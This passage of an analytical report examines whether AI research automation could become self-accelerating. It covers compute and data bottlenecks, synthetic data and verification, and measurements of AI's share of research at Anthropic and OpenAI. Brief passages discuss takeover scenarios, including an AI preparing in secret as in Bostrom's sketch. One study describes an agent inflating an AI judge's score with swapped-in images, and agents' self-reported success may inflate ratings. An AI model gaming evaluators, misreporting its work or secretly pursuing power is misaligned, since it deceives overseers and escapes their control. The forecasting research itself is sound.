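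Forethought finds a cap below 10 implausible and a cap below 30 somewhat implausible. With abundant labour, a company could optimise every part of its software, design much better experiments and stop each experiment as soon as the result was clear. A washing-machine factory has much less to gain from such work. Forethought therefore thinks ε most likely lies between 0.83 and 1, though it acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low cap.

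Some improvements don't need large experiments. Researchers can write better scaffolding, the software that lets a finished model use tools and plan its work, or they can train the next model on synthetic data, which is output from an existing model. Compute is essential in the substitution formula, but Forethought argues that it would stop progress only if it blocked all of these routes. Some of them still use a lot of compute, and generating synthetic data was already among OpenAI's costs in 2024.

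The most important counterargument is probably that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments, as long as the models in those experiments stay equally capable. Both inputs to the formula then double, so research effort doubles whatever the value of ε. The condition for explosive growth is therefore φ + λ > 1, even if labour can't replace compute at all.

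A sceptic can reply that only experiments near the frontier matter, and that efficiency gains do not increase their number, because a company that uses the gains to train more capable models must also test its ideas on more capable models. Forethought answers that researchers may be able to extrapolate from ever smaller experiments. It adds that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell significantly over the previous ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of AI compute. If these experiments were a bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it did not.

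This history is less reassuring than it looks. Companies hired many more researchers in those years, and their work may have made up for the shortage of experiments. That would support Forethought's view that labour can replace compute, but some of the apparent progress in algorithms may have come from the larger training runs.

Forethought estimates an overall 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware. At the recent rate of about tenfold a year, that growth would take five years. Forethought calls these numbers very tentative, but is more confident that compute would matter less at the start, because values of ε between 0.83 and 1 give similar results until AI labour exceeds the human contribution by several orders of magnitude. The bottleneck is therefore a weaker objection to the few years of rapid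 progress that Bostrom's route to power might need.

### Methods that pay off only at large scale

Fixed hardware could also limit how much a discovery helps after researchers have tested it. One influential estimate is that language model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where this progress came from. They took a small modern language model, replaced its improvements with older methods, and measured how much more compute it needed to perform equally well. Most improvements had less than a twofold effect, and the tested improvements together produced less than a tenfold gain. Adding estimates for improvements they could not test still left the total gain below 100-fold.

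Much of the missing progress appeared when they compared models of different sizes. The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, had replaced an older design called the LSTM, which processes text one piece at a time. At a modest level of performance, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer, and at a higher level it needed 29 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to the largest budgets of 2023 and added the other improvements:

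| Source of progress, 2012 to 2023 | Gain at 2023 budgets | Grows with scale? |
|---|---|---|
| Switching from the LSTM to early transformers | 352 times | Yes |
| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7 times | Yes |
| All other improvements they counted | 2.6 times | No |
| Total | 3,360 times | |

The two gains that grow with scale account for 88 per cent of the total, measured logarithmically. A developer with a budget of only 10¹⁶ operations might see a total gain of about 20 times.

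These figures depend on a long extrapolation, because the largest transformer tested had 29 million adjustable numbers, a tiny fraction of the number in a leading model. They also leave a factor of 6.5 unexplained and exclude later advances, such as models that reason at length before they answer. But the main conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figures. If the transformer's advantage grows with scale, a company that trains larger and larger transformers will seem to make steady algorithmic progress relative to the LSTM, even if it discovers nothing new.

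A simple formula shows how this could stop a feedback loop on fixed hardware. Let *E* be algorithmic efficiency, *T* training compute and *Q* capability. Forecasters usually assume that efficiency and compute multiply, so that

*Q* = *E* × *T*.

If *T* is 100, raising *E* from 100 to 200 doubles capability from 10,000 to 20,000. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme alternative,

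*Q* = min(*E*, *T*) × *T*,

where "min" means the smaller of the two numbers. Better algorithms now help only until *E* reaches *T*. With *T* at 100, capability rises to 10,000 and stays there, however good the algorithms become. If the company doubles its training compute to 200, the unused algorithms become useful and capability rises to 40,000. An AI researcher on fixed hardware could therefore keep making real discoveries without producing a more capable successor, and the feedback loop would stop.

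Actual algorithms are presumably somewhere between the two formulas. When Forethought estimated the return to research, *r*, it allowed for the effect by multiplying its figure by 9/16, or 0.56. The new results suggest a smaller multiplier of 0.44, because Cunningham and colleagues summarise them as showing that efficiency grew 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier, so it doubled only 0.44 times as often at small scale. Using 0.44 instead of 0.56 would lower Forethought's final *r* from 1.2 to about 0.9, just below the threshold for acceleration. This substitution is rough, because progress at a fixed large scale could be faster than at a small one.

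Cunningham and colleagues also raise the counterargument that AI companies may have found methods that suit large scale because they expected to have more compute every year. The companies had little reason to look for methods that make the best use of a fixed amount of compute, and they couldn't have tested methods that needed more compute than they had. If the number of chips stopped growing, or if a company told an AI to improve itself on the chips it had, research might turn towards getting more from small training runs.

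The incentive is real, but nobody knows how fast such research would go. University researchers with small budgets have had the same incentive, but the gains at small scale were modest. However, they had far less labour than a company with millions of automated researchers would have.

Good ideas can also be hard to recognise without large experiments. Henry Josephson of the University of Chicago's XLab reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) that the improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate. Extrapolating from small models of several sizes can help, and Gundlach and colleagues used this method with very small models to detect that the transformer's advantage grows with scale. But they already knew that the transformer had won, whereas an AI looking for the next such design would have to pick it out from thousands of candidates.

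### Getting more chips

The cap on research effort rises in proportion to the amount of hardware. If ε is 0.67, unlimited labour can multiply research effort by 4 with today's chips and by 12 with three times as many. Methods that need large scale would also become useful with more chips. An AI company whose software progress had stalled could therefore use its AI to obtain more hardware.

The simplest way to turn better AI into more compute is to sell AI services and spend the money on chips. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies' revenues have grown about threefold a year. However, investors have paid for much of the companies' spending, so the feedback from better AI to more chips depends partly on what investors expect AI to earn later.

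With this loop included, progress can sustain its own acceleration if the combined strength of three feedback routes exceeds 1. The first is the software loop. The second spends revenue on training compute and data, which make AI more capable directly. The third spends revenue on compute for experiments and AI researchers, who then find better algorithms. If their strengths were 0.6, 0.25 and 0.2, for example, the total would be 1.05, and progress would accelerate even though none of the three would be enough alone. Nobody has measured the strengths of the two revenue routes well enough to calculate the real total.

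AI could also help make better chips and more of them. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish a chip technology loop, in which AI takes over research at companies that design chips and chip-making equipment, from a chip production loop, in which robots build and run the factories. They expect AI to automate software research before chip research or production. Chip engineers pass on much of their knowledge in person, which leaves less written material to train an AI on, and their experiments need physical equipment. Chip production would also require advanced robots, which have improved relatively slowly.

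These loops would start later but are more likely to accelerate. Setting aside human obstacles such as regulation and conflict, Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration at about 50 per cent for software alone, 75 per cent for software and chip technology together, and 90 per cent if AI also automates chip production. The last figure is high because twice as many robots could build roughly twice as many factories, chips and new robots. If AI or the robots themselves also improved the robots' design, output would more than double when inputs doubled, unless raw materials became too scarce.

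The hardware loops would also allow more progress than software alone. Davidson and colleagues estimate that software could raise effective compute by about 13 orders of magnitude before it reached physical limits. Better chip technology could add about 6 more, and making more chips could add about 5, or more with solar energy captured in space.

The supply of chips is already tight. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a page of research summaries, reported in May 2026 that demand for AI processing appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. Memory had grown to nearly two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components, so making more AI chips also requires making much more memory.

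The leading AI companies use less than half of the world's AI compute, so they can expand for a while by taking a larger share. After that, the world would have to build computing capacity faster. Epoch AI notes that investment in AI was already approaching $1 trillion a year and that such an acceleration would require dramatic economic changes. If this investment tripled every year, as OpenAI's compute spending did in 2026, it would reach $81 trillion after four years, most of the world's current annual output. Cheaper chips would let compute grow faster than spending, but spending would still limit that growth.

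Data centres also need sites and electricity. Cunningham and colleagues list electricity as one possible constraint on future growth in compute. They also cite a report that at least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled because of local opposition in the first three months of 2026, and that projects worth $85 billion had been cancelled over three years.

Even with enough money and electricity, hardware takes longer to improve than software. Davidson and colleagues put the training time for a leading new model at about three months. A new chip design can go into production within weeks, but at recent growth rates, making as many new chips as already exist would take about a year. A new chip factory takes years to build.

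By Burtsev's formula, a gain that grows by half in each cycle would double in ten months if the cycle lasted six months. If building a chip factory stretched the cycle to three years, doubling would take at least five years. AI might shorten the cycle by finding faster ways to build factories, but a company would still have to build at least one before its AI could benefit from the chips.

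## Data as a bottleneck

AI companies also need data for several stages of training. In the first, pretraining, a model processes trillions of words of text, mostly from the web, and learns to predict what comes next, with the text itself providing the correct answer. An AI can generate as much new text as its chips allow, but it can't supply facts it doesn't have.

Later stages of training teach the model to do useful work. Expert demonstrations are worked examples for it to imitate, such as a doctor's reasoning about a diagnosis. For human feedback, people compare the model's answers, and developers train it to produce the kind people prefer. A reinforcement-learning environment is software the model practices in, such as a copy of a shopping website, with tasks to complete and a program that scores each attempt.

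An AI can produce all of these too. It can demonstrate tasks it already does well, rate its own answers and write the code for new environments. The hard part is usually making sure the answers it learns from are right.

### How much algorithmic progress is data progress

Forecasters often divide AI progress into growth in compute and a remainder they call algorithmic progress. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that a large fraction of this remainder comes from better data. Millidge compares two language models, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's older Llama 2, whose architectures and training methods are practically identical. Qwen3 performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, whereas Qwen3 was also trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions that resemble the tests people give to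 models.

Millidge also points to AI companies' spending on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, and he believes most of it came from large AI companies. The money pays doctors and other experts to write questions and worked answers.

If Millidge is right, an AI that could improve algorithms but not collect data would lack one of the main sources of past progress. It might design a better architecture in a day and then wait months for experts to write new examples. Millidge thinks covering every human skill this way would be slow and extremely expensive, and unlikely to lead suddenly to superintelligence. He acknowledges that his claim rests on experience in the field rather than detailed evidence.

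An earlier finding seems to point the other way. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, the source of the 22,000-fold estimate of efficiency gains, studied about 230 models from 2012 to 2023. They described a model's prediction error as

error = *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β,

where *N* is the effective size of the model, *D* is the effective amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. "Effective" means that better algorithms count as extra size or extra text. If a new method makes a model perform as though it had read twice as much, *D* doubles even though the text is the same.

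Most of the algorithmic gains appeared in *D*. Between a 2012 design and GPT-3, for example, better use of data accounted for 16.8 per cent of the improvement and better use of model size for 2.1 per cent. Larger models and more text accounted for the rest. A shortage of text matters less if algorithms keep getting more out of the same text. Cunningham and colleagues cite the gains in data use as a reason to doubt that data will be a bottleneck.

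However, the formula doesn't separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better text. If a company replaces poor web pages with good ones, its model learns more per word, and *D* rises just as it would with a better algorithm. The finding is therefore compatible with Millidge's claim. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho later called the split between data and model size "pretty weak evidence" because small changes to the statistical method could reverse it.

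Researchers have to vary the two causes independently to separate them, as Millidge proposed. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an article on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, reports an experiment that did this by combining public training methods from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same period. At 10¹⁹ operations, the newest text reduced the compute needed for a given test score 12-fold, while the newest methods reduced it 3.7-fold.

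This affects estimates of the return to research, *r*. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of about 1 used Ho and colleagues' figure for algorithmic progress, which includes gains from better data. In the experiment, better methods produced only about a third of the gains, measured logarithmically. If the same were true at leading companies, *r* would be about 0.3 for an AI that could improve only methods, far below the threshold for acceleration.

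That calculation is probably too pessimistic. The experiment used tiny models, which benefit most from carefully chosen text because they can absorb so little. Small training runs also can't show the value of methods that make very large ones possible. And the 12-fold gain came mainly from better extraction and filtering of existing web pages, which an AI could do without collecting new data. As Ryan Greenblatt pointed out to the researchers, AIs doing this research could train models on different selections of text and see which worked best. They would need chips for those tests, and the limited amount of good text on the web would cap the gains from filtering.

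### Synthetic data and automatic checks

Once the existing text runs short, a model can generate many answers to a problem, let a program check them and train on those that pass. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a model that writes complete video games from one-paragraph descriptions. The researchers first trained the model on 111 reference games. The model then wrote eight new games for each training description, and the researchers added those that launched without an error to the training data and retrained it. After three rounds, the share of its games that launched had risen from 8.8 to 42.2 per cent on four kinds of game that it had never trained on.

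The result depended on a strict check. A more lenient check, which only opened and closed each project, accepted 887 of the first model's 888 games, although just 73 of them launched properly. One round of training with the lenient check produced no improvement, while one round with the strict check raised the success rate to 13.6 per cent.

Zhou and colleagues then measured the effect of mistakes in the check. They trained a smaller model on 1,300 solutions to programming problems and varied the share that were correct:

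| Correct solutions in the training data | Gain on new problems, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 100% | 7.4 |
| 75% | 5.4 |
| 50% | 3.6 |
| 25% | 1.9 |

The gain was roughly proportional to the share of correct solutions. Wrongly rejecting good solutions did almost no harm, even when the researchers withheld three quarters of them, as long as enough remained to train on. This wouldn't hold for reinforcement learning that also penalises failed attempts, because training would then push the model away from the good solutions that were wrongly rejected.

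In these experiments, the game engine and the programming tests give correct answers, but only about what they test. By the third round, about 14 in every 100 games both launched and matched their description, up from 5. However, the share of launched games that matched fell from over half to about a third, because the model had improved most at making games that launch, which is what the engine checked.

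A company could ask another AI to judge qualities that a program can't measure, but an AI judge is easier to fool. In the same study, an agent raised an AI judge's score for a game's art 1.8-fold by replacing plain coloured shapes with ready-made images, without changing the game's code.

A model can also improve by training on its own unchecked output. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had a model with 30 billion parameters write one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems, then trained it on those solutions, whether or not they were correct. Its success rate on a separate set of problems rose from 42.4 to 55.3 per cent.

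Zhang and colleagues explain this in terms of how a model chooses each word. At some points in a program only one continuation is correct, while at others several would work. They excluded unlikely words when generating the training solutions, so the model learned to avoid stray errors where only one continuation is correct and kept its variety where several would work. They conclude that the model already had abilities that its usual way of choosing words did not bring out. The method should therefore stop producing improvements once the model fully uses those abilities.

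Repeated training on unchecked model output can make a model worse, which researchers call model collapse. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) notes that errors from one generation can persist through later ones. Developers can add fresh real data or check the synthetic data. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) finds, in a simplified mathematical setting, that whether filtering improves a model in the short term depends partly on how biased the checker is and how much it rejects. For example, a checker slightly biased towards long answers would favour them in every generation.

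### Self-play

A model that checks its own answers still needs problems to solve, and in self-play it creates them itself. *Absolute Zero* (2025) describes a single model that invents tasks, tries to solve them and learns from both activities, with no outside data. Training rewards it for inventing tasks that are hard but learnable. For programming tasks, running the code gives the correct answer. *SPELL* (2025) points out that this works only in fields where a program can verify the result.

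*Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) uses a majority vote to try to avoid that limit. One copy of the model writes a question, another answers it several times, and training rewards the most common answer. This improved results in multiplication, algebra and programming.

A majority vote works only when the model is usually right. If the model answers a question correctly four times out of ten and makes the same mistake the other six times, training rewards the mistake and makes it more common. Zhang and colleagues note that such rewards have led to collapse when training continued for a long time.

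*Explorer-Zero* (2026) replaces the vote with a simulated world, such as a household or a set of phone-style apps, and compares its state after the model's attempt with a reference state. The result doesn't depend on the model's own assessment, but someone has to build the simulation first.

### Environments that AI builds

AI systems increasingly build the environments used for reinforcement learning. The RLVE project built 400 environments by hand. In *Agent World Model* (2026), an automated process produced 1,000, each with its own code and database. *EnvSched* (2026) lists another project that generated 191 environments with about 7,000 scenarios. Developers want these substitutes for real services because reinforcement learning may need thousands of interactions with each environment, and many real services offer no way for a program to use them.

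The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how AI agents divide the work of building training environments. In one system, the first agent sets up a piece of software, the second writes tests for it and the third writes the problem to solve. In another, agents break a working system to create repair tasks. *SPADE* (2026) trains the AI that designs the environments together with the AI that practises in them, so the tasks change as the practising AI improves.

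This is the most direct way for an AI with excellent programming skills to make its own data. Ho suggests that better environments alone might drive a software intelligence explosion, but says he doesn't know how far this could go.

In a synthetic environment, the code supplies the correct answer. In a simulated booking system, for instance, a program can look up the right name and date in the database. The answer is wrong if the code contains a mistake, and even correct code may simulate a world that is tidier than the real one. *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) reports that synthetic environments are often idealised and so don't match the conditions in which agents later work. *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (2025) has a model write both the tasks and the programs that check them. It acknowledges that these tasks may differ from real ones, though they can still help if they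 require the same skills.

The mismatch between simulated and real work should matter least for AI research and programming, where the real work also takes place in software. A simulated customer, by contrast, behaves the way the AI already predicts customers will behave, so practising on it can't correct those predictions.

### Learning more from the same text

The remaining option is to get more out of existing human data, most simply by training on the same text repeatedly. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) summarises earlier work which found that up to four passes are nearly as good as new text, but that further passes soon add little.

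*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) tests an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are combined. The researchers built it by giving an existing model further training on 4 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. The ensemble outperformed ordinary training on 73 billion tokens, which the researchers count as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency.

When a company trains an ensemble of models, the correct answers still come from the original text, so a model's own mistakes don't accumulate. But no method can teach a model something that the text gives no clue to. Training several models also takes more compute than training one, so on fixed hardware, ensembles ease a shortage of data but worsen the shortage of chips.

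People learn from far less data than language models do, so an AI researcher might find methods that need less of it. Finding such methods is a problem in algorithms, so an AI that couldn't collect data could still work on it.

### Data from wider use

A more capable AI could also obtain data by doing more of the world's work. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) presents an economic model of this process. Work leaves records, such as call transcripts or legal files, and companies train AI on them. The AI then does more of the work, output rises, and the extra output produces more records. Data from one task can also improve AI at similar tasks.

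The new data may pile up where there is already plenty. Let σ measure how easily the economy can replace one task's output with another's, and let η measure how strongly extra data raises AI's productivity. If data from one task don't help with any other, the model leads to full automation in the long run when

σ ≤ 1 / η.

If σ is higher, companies may keep moving their machines to the tasks with the most data. Those tasks then generate more data, while people continue to do the other tasks. If data from each task can help with every other task, at least through a chain of similar ones, full automation follows for any values of σ and η. Automation may still begin in a few data-rich industries and take a long time to spread.

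Even then, the last tasks take a long time to automate. With a fixed stock of machines, the share of tasks that people do falls as a power law. For example, if the share were inversely proportional to time and stood at 10 per cent after 10 years, it would be 5 per cent after 20 years and still 1 per cent after 100. But Farboodi and colleagues find that growth becomes explosive if the economy can also build more machines.

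Data in this loop are a by-product of work, so they can't accumulate faster than AI and people do the work. A company can run many copies of an AI, but each copy needs a real customer, patient or building site, and permission to use the records. Some results, such as whether a treatment worked, take months to appear no matter how fast the AI runs. Cunningham and colleagues expect economic feedback loops to be slower than the software loop for AI research, though they found very little information on how much AI companies spend on data.

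The loop also favours AI that people use openly. An AI preparing in secret, as in Bostrom's sketch of a takeover, would have few real customers to learn from and would depend mostly on data it generated itself.

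## How much AI now contributes to AI research

By the middle of 2026, AI wrote most of Anthropic's code, and the company's researchers typically believed that AI made them about four times as productive. Yet Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported in August that the company did not believe its research was moving even twice as fast as it would without AI. The feedback loop depends on how much AI speeds up research, but most published figures measure earlier steps, such as how much code AI writes or how quickly it finishes a task.

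### Code and self-reported productivity

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the lines of code that the company merged into its production software in May. Before Anthropic launched its programming agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The 80 per cent figure may be slightly too low, because Anthropic can't trace every line that Claude wrote and other software generated some of the remaining lines automatically.

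Claude's share of the lines of code can overstate its share of the work, because a researcher might spend a week working out which 20 lines to change while Claude writes 2,000 lines of routine tests in an hour. The same problem affects another of Anthropic's figures, that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

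In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people in its research teams how much they produced with its Mythos Preview model, compared with what they would have produced on the same kinds of project without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the real gain was somewhat smaller, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question. METR surveyed technical workers in early 2026 and got lower answers, between 1.4 and 2 times (Cunningham et al.).

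People can badly misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers worked on software projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. They took 19 per cent longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. AI has improved so much since then that the slowdown is now only of historical interest, but the gap between belief and measurement is still a reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much AI helps them.

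METR (2026) made a similar criticism of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which relied on an earlier staff survey. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed it. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before automating all of it.

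### A 52-fold speed-up

Anthropic also tests each new model by giving it code that trains a small AI system and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

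The task stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the models improved and now far exceed people at this kind of work. The number 52 means little by itself, since it depends on how inefficient the original code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up in real training. There is much less to gain when people have already tuned the code. Karpathy's agent, for example, cut the training time of his small language model by only about 11 per cent in two days.

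The test also has a fixed goal and an automatic score, the conditions that suit AI best. Cunningham and colleagues note that in companies' reports on recent models, AI generally outperformed people on optimisation problems, even when the people had 8 to 40 hours, but solved few complex debugging problems.

### The share of research that Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic published a measure that covers more of the research process. It uses an Epoch AI scale that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI finds a problem, develops and tests a solution, and puts it into use without human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" means AL4, where AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.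 More than 90 per cent of the work had reached at least AL3, where AI can do large parts of a task under close direction, but none had reached AL5.

Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings from Slack messages and other internal documents. Ratings based only on written records could easily miss the hour a researcher spent thinking before typing the instruction. They might also count a task as successful only because an agent reported that it was.

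The share of tasks that AI leads can rise even if AI takes over none of the existing work. Suppose people do 100 tasks, and AI makes it practical to do 35 more that nobody would otherwise have attempted. AI then leads 35 tasks out of 135, or 26 per cent, while people still do the original 100. Anthropic says that some of Claude's work would not have happened without AI. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same.

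OpenAI's "automated research intern" also works under human direction and often needs help with longer tasks. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. That growth figure doesn't show how large the share became. It must have started at 1 per cent or less, and if it started at 0.01 per cent, it had only reached 1 per cent by July. Still, OpenAI presumably would not have increased the share so much unless the models were useful.

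### Choosing what to try next

Anthropic has also tried to measure research taste. It searched records of real work from early 2026 and found 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. It showed various models only the work up to each moment and asked them what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51 per cent of the time. Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026.

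These were all moments when the researcher had chosen badly. Anthropic repeated the test with 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and the models won only about 20 per cent of the time. If researchers chose well nine times out of ten, a model with these success rates would beat them in about 24 per cent of all decisions (0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 64). So the test shows clear improvement from one model to the next, but not that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. Claude might be most useful as a second opinion, if researchers could tell when to take its advice.

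Choosing between existing research ideas may be easier for AI than coming up with new ones. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which AI predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than human experts.

Anthropic also gave a team of Claude agents a whole research project on whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. This matters because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Scores were expected to fall between that of the weak model alone and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap between these two scores in about a week. The agents proposed and ran their own experiments and shared their findings. They closed 97 per cent of the gap in a combined 800 hours of work,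 using about $18,000 of compute.

The agents designed every experiment themselves, which went well beyond making existing code run faster. But people chose the problem and the scoring method, so the agents could always measure their progress. The solution also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

AI did worse in an independent test without such a score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both resulting studies. Another attempt at one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome. Two cases are too few to give a success rate, but they fit the pattern in Anthropic's results, where AI does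 best when someone else has defined success.

### Why faster work need not mean faster progress

Suppose a research project takes ten weeks. Researchers spend four weeks writing code, three waiting for experiments, and three deciding what to do and checking the results. If AI makes the coding eight times as fast, it takes half a week and the whole project takes 6.5 weeks, which is about 1.5 times as fast as before. Even if coding took no time, the project would still need six weeks.

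Amdahl's law, from computer science, says that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the speed of the whole. Anthropic says it has already encountered this limit, because its engineers now produce code faster than people can review it. Its staff also have far more ideas and new projects than the company can pursue.

An internal study that Anthropic published on 16 October 2026 found that, by August, the agents that employees directed were running for six times as many hours as the employees worked. However, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, agents spent about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for a person to respond. At that rate, doubling an agent's speed would shorten a 100-minute session by only 10 minutes. The share of sessions devoted to setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10 per cent in autumn 2025 to 22 per cent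 in spring 2026.

The Russian technology site iXBT adds in *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026) that reading everything Claude produced in these sessions could take more than half of the working week in some teams. The study was not an experiment, and Anthropic was growing and reorganising while it adopted the agents, so the company can't attribute all the changes to AI.

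People could remove some of these delays by checking less, or by letting AI check the work. Anthropic already has Claude review every proposed change to its code. In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that these reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the claude.ai website, leaving the rest for people to find.

### Has AI progress accelerated?

The most direct approach is to measure whether a company's models are improving faster, regardless of how AI helps. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the report Anthropic published with the model in September 2026, found no sustained twofold acceleration. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam similarly read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

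METR has since found signs of a substantial acceleration at Anthropic. It worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewing staff and seeing internal data on compute, training and unreleased models. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR used Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores to estimate how much faster the company's models were improving. It estimated that they had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also gave a wider overall range of 1.3 to 3.

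METR concluded that growth in compute did not explain the acceleration. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development, though with great uncertainty. If AI accounted for 80 per cent of the increase from 1 to 1.9 times the earlier pace, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

The two findings are compatible, since 1.9 is less than 2 and METR's range extends well to either side. They also measure slightly different things. In August, Anthropic compared its research with what it could have done without AI, while METR compared recent progress with a period when researchers already had some help from AI.

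METR's estimate has several weaknesses. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved overall. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster. Outsiders can't fully verify the estimate, because Anthropic removed most of the unpublished evidence that METR considered most useful, saying the details could help its competitors.

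Even so, this is better evidence than the staff surveys, because METR measured what the models could do. In informal Slack polls that October, some employees claimed that the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. If they were even roughly right, most of the saved time did not lead to faster progress.

A pace 1.9 times as fast does not show that the acceleration is self-sustaining, because AI might have sped up research only once, and Anthropic was still adding people and chips. METR found that its researchers used AI mainly as an assistant, though it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions could soon become more important.

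### The 15 per cent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues estimated how much more useful each improvement in AI would have to be for progress to sustain its own acceleration. Their condition is that three terms multiply to more than 1: the return to research, the response of capability to efficiency, and the response of research effort to capability. They used rough values for the first two and solved for the third.

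The analysis uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to measure capability. In Epoch AI's data on past models, doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points, and multiplying it by ten adds about 15. If a gain in algorithmic efficiency helps as much as an equal increase in compute, doubling efficiency also adds about 4.5 points. In the formula, this is 6.5 points per unit of the natural logarithm of efficiency.

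Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research, *r*, at 1. Let *s* be the rise in research effort for each extra ECI point. The condition becomes

1 × *s* × 6.5 > 1,

so *s* must be greater than about 0.15. In other words, a model that scores one point higher has to make research about 15 per cent more productive. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7.

The threshold makes sense if we follow one doubling of efficiency. When *r* is 1, a company has to double its research effort each time efficiency doubles to keep progress from slowing. The doubling makes its models about 4.5 points better. If each point makes research about 15 per cent more productive, 4.5 points roughly double research effort, which is just enough to maintain the pace.

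To see how close AI companies were, Cunningham and colleagues compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside Claude Code in February 2025 and which scores 16 points less. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any more productive. If AI now makes them four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff estimated, each point has added

ln(4) / 16 = 0.087,

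or about 9 per cent. The three terms then multiply to about 0.56. If outside inputs stopped growing and researchers lost nothing by working in parallel, each doubling of efficiency would take about 35 per cent longer than the last.

The table shows how the product changes with the gain in productivity. The last column uses an *r* of about 2.1, which follows from the estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year.

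| Research productivity after 16 ECI points | Rise per point | Product if *r* = 1 | Product if *r* = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2% | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2 times | 4% | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4 times | 9% | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 12 times | 16% | 1.01 | 2.12 |

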